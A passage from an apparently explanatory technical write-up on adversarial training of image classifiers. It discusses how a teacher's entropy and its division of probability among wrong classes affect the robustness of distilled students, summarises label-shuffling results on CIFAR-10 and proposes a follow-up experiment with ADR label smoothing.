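The less robust teacher produced much more robust students. Part of the gap would disappear with early stopping, because the other students lost more robustness after their peak. The teachers also differ in size and training, so this pair alone can't show that entropy is responsible. But across a wider set of public models, students did better when their teachers had higher entropy on unlearnable images, and tended to do worse when their teachers were more robust.

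This doesn't show that a good teacher must rank the wrong classes well. The theory has only one wrong class, so there is nothing to rank. In the experiments, entropy depends on both the total probability given to the wrong classes and how it is divided among them. A uniform distribution over ten classes has an entropy of 2.303 in natural logarithms, so the better teacher's targets were fairly close to uniform on the unlearnable images. Such targets resemble the result of applying a lot of uniform smoothing to the hardest images.

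A random-label test also suggests that class identity matters little for these images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of all the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. The model eventually fitted almost all the shuffled labels under attack, yet its robust test accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images reduced that accuracy much more. If even the correct label adds so little on the hardest tenth of the images, dividing probability more accurately among the wrong classes seems unlikely to add much there, though it could still help on the other images.

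Self-distillation avoids one cause of this failure, because the teacher has the same design as the student and can't use features which that design makes inaccessible. The teacher can still pass on memorised labels, though. Lee and Chung trained a new network using a teacher of the same design, and found that robust overfitting decreased when the teacher was an earlier network's best checkpoint but got worse when it was the last checkpoint.

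### Shuffling a teacher's wrong classes

The most direct evidence on the wrong-class distribution comes from Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, then trained student networks with the same architecture to match its logits on clean images. They changed the teacher's logits in several ways and tested the students with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

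| Targets for the student | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits, unchanged | 75.2 | 30.4 |
| Largest logit kept, the rest shuffled | 77.6 | 13.3 |
| Teacher's mistakes corrected, then the rest shuffled | 92.1 | 0.1 |
| Robust teacher's logit values in an ordinary teacher's class order | 87.9 | 0.0 |

Shuffling reassigns the teacher's lower logits among the classes without changing their values. When the teacher is right, the labelled class keeps the same probability, and only the split among the wrong classes changes. Robust accuracy still fell by more than half. Keeping the three largest logits in place preserved almost 80% of the unshuffled student's robustness, and keeping seven preserved about 99%.

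Shuffling also adds random noise to the targets, which a student might memorise. Seguin and colleagues therefore tried replacing the lower logits with their average, which gives the wrong classes equal probability without adding noise. They report qualitatively similar results. This is a less exact test of how dividing probability among the wrong classes matters, because averaging unequal logits also lowers those classes' total probability after the softmax.

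The teacher misclassified 19.6% of the training images. In the third row of the table, Seguin and colleagues swapped the teacher's largest logit on those images with the logit of the correct class. The student then had almost no robustness, even though it still received a different confidence level for each image. They conclude that most of the 13.3% had come from the teacher's mistakes, which reveal one class that an image resembles.

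The last row shows that not every learned ranking is useful. An ordinary network also captures which classes are similar, but its ranking gave the student no robustness. Seguin and colleagues found that images with similar logits in a robust network tend to share colours and shapes, while images with similar logits in an ordinary network look more varied and mostly belong to the same class. The useful similarities may therefore be the ones that survive an attack.

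These students saw only clean images, so all their robustness had to come from the teacher's outputs. In adversarial training, most of the robustness comes from the perturbed images, so how the probability is divided among the wrong classes could matter far less. The success of difficulty-proportional smoothing suggests this, since it divides the probability equally among them.

The same kind of manipulation could be tried in adversarial training. Each image's target would keep the probability ADR gives the labelled class, but divide the rest equally among the other classes. For the ambiguous cat photograph, this would lower "dog" from 0.375 to 0.058 and raise "truck" from 0.019 to 0.058. Another version could divide the rest according to ADR's average targets for all cats. If equal division did as well as the original targets, ADR's gain would come from the amount of smoothing. If the class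 average did better than equal division, knowing that cats generally resemble dogs would be useful in training. Any further advantage of the original targets would come from information about the individual image.

All versions should use weight averaging, and the attack should use one-hot labels. The differences between versions may be even smaller than ADR's gain over weight averaging, so each version would need several runs. Repeating the experiment at 12/255 and 16/255 would show whether the way probability is divided among the wrong classes matters more as perturbations grow.
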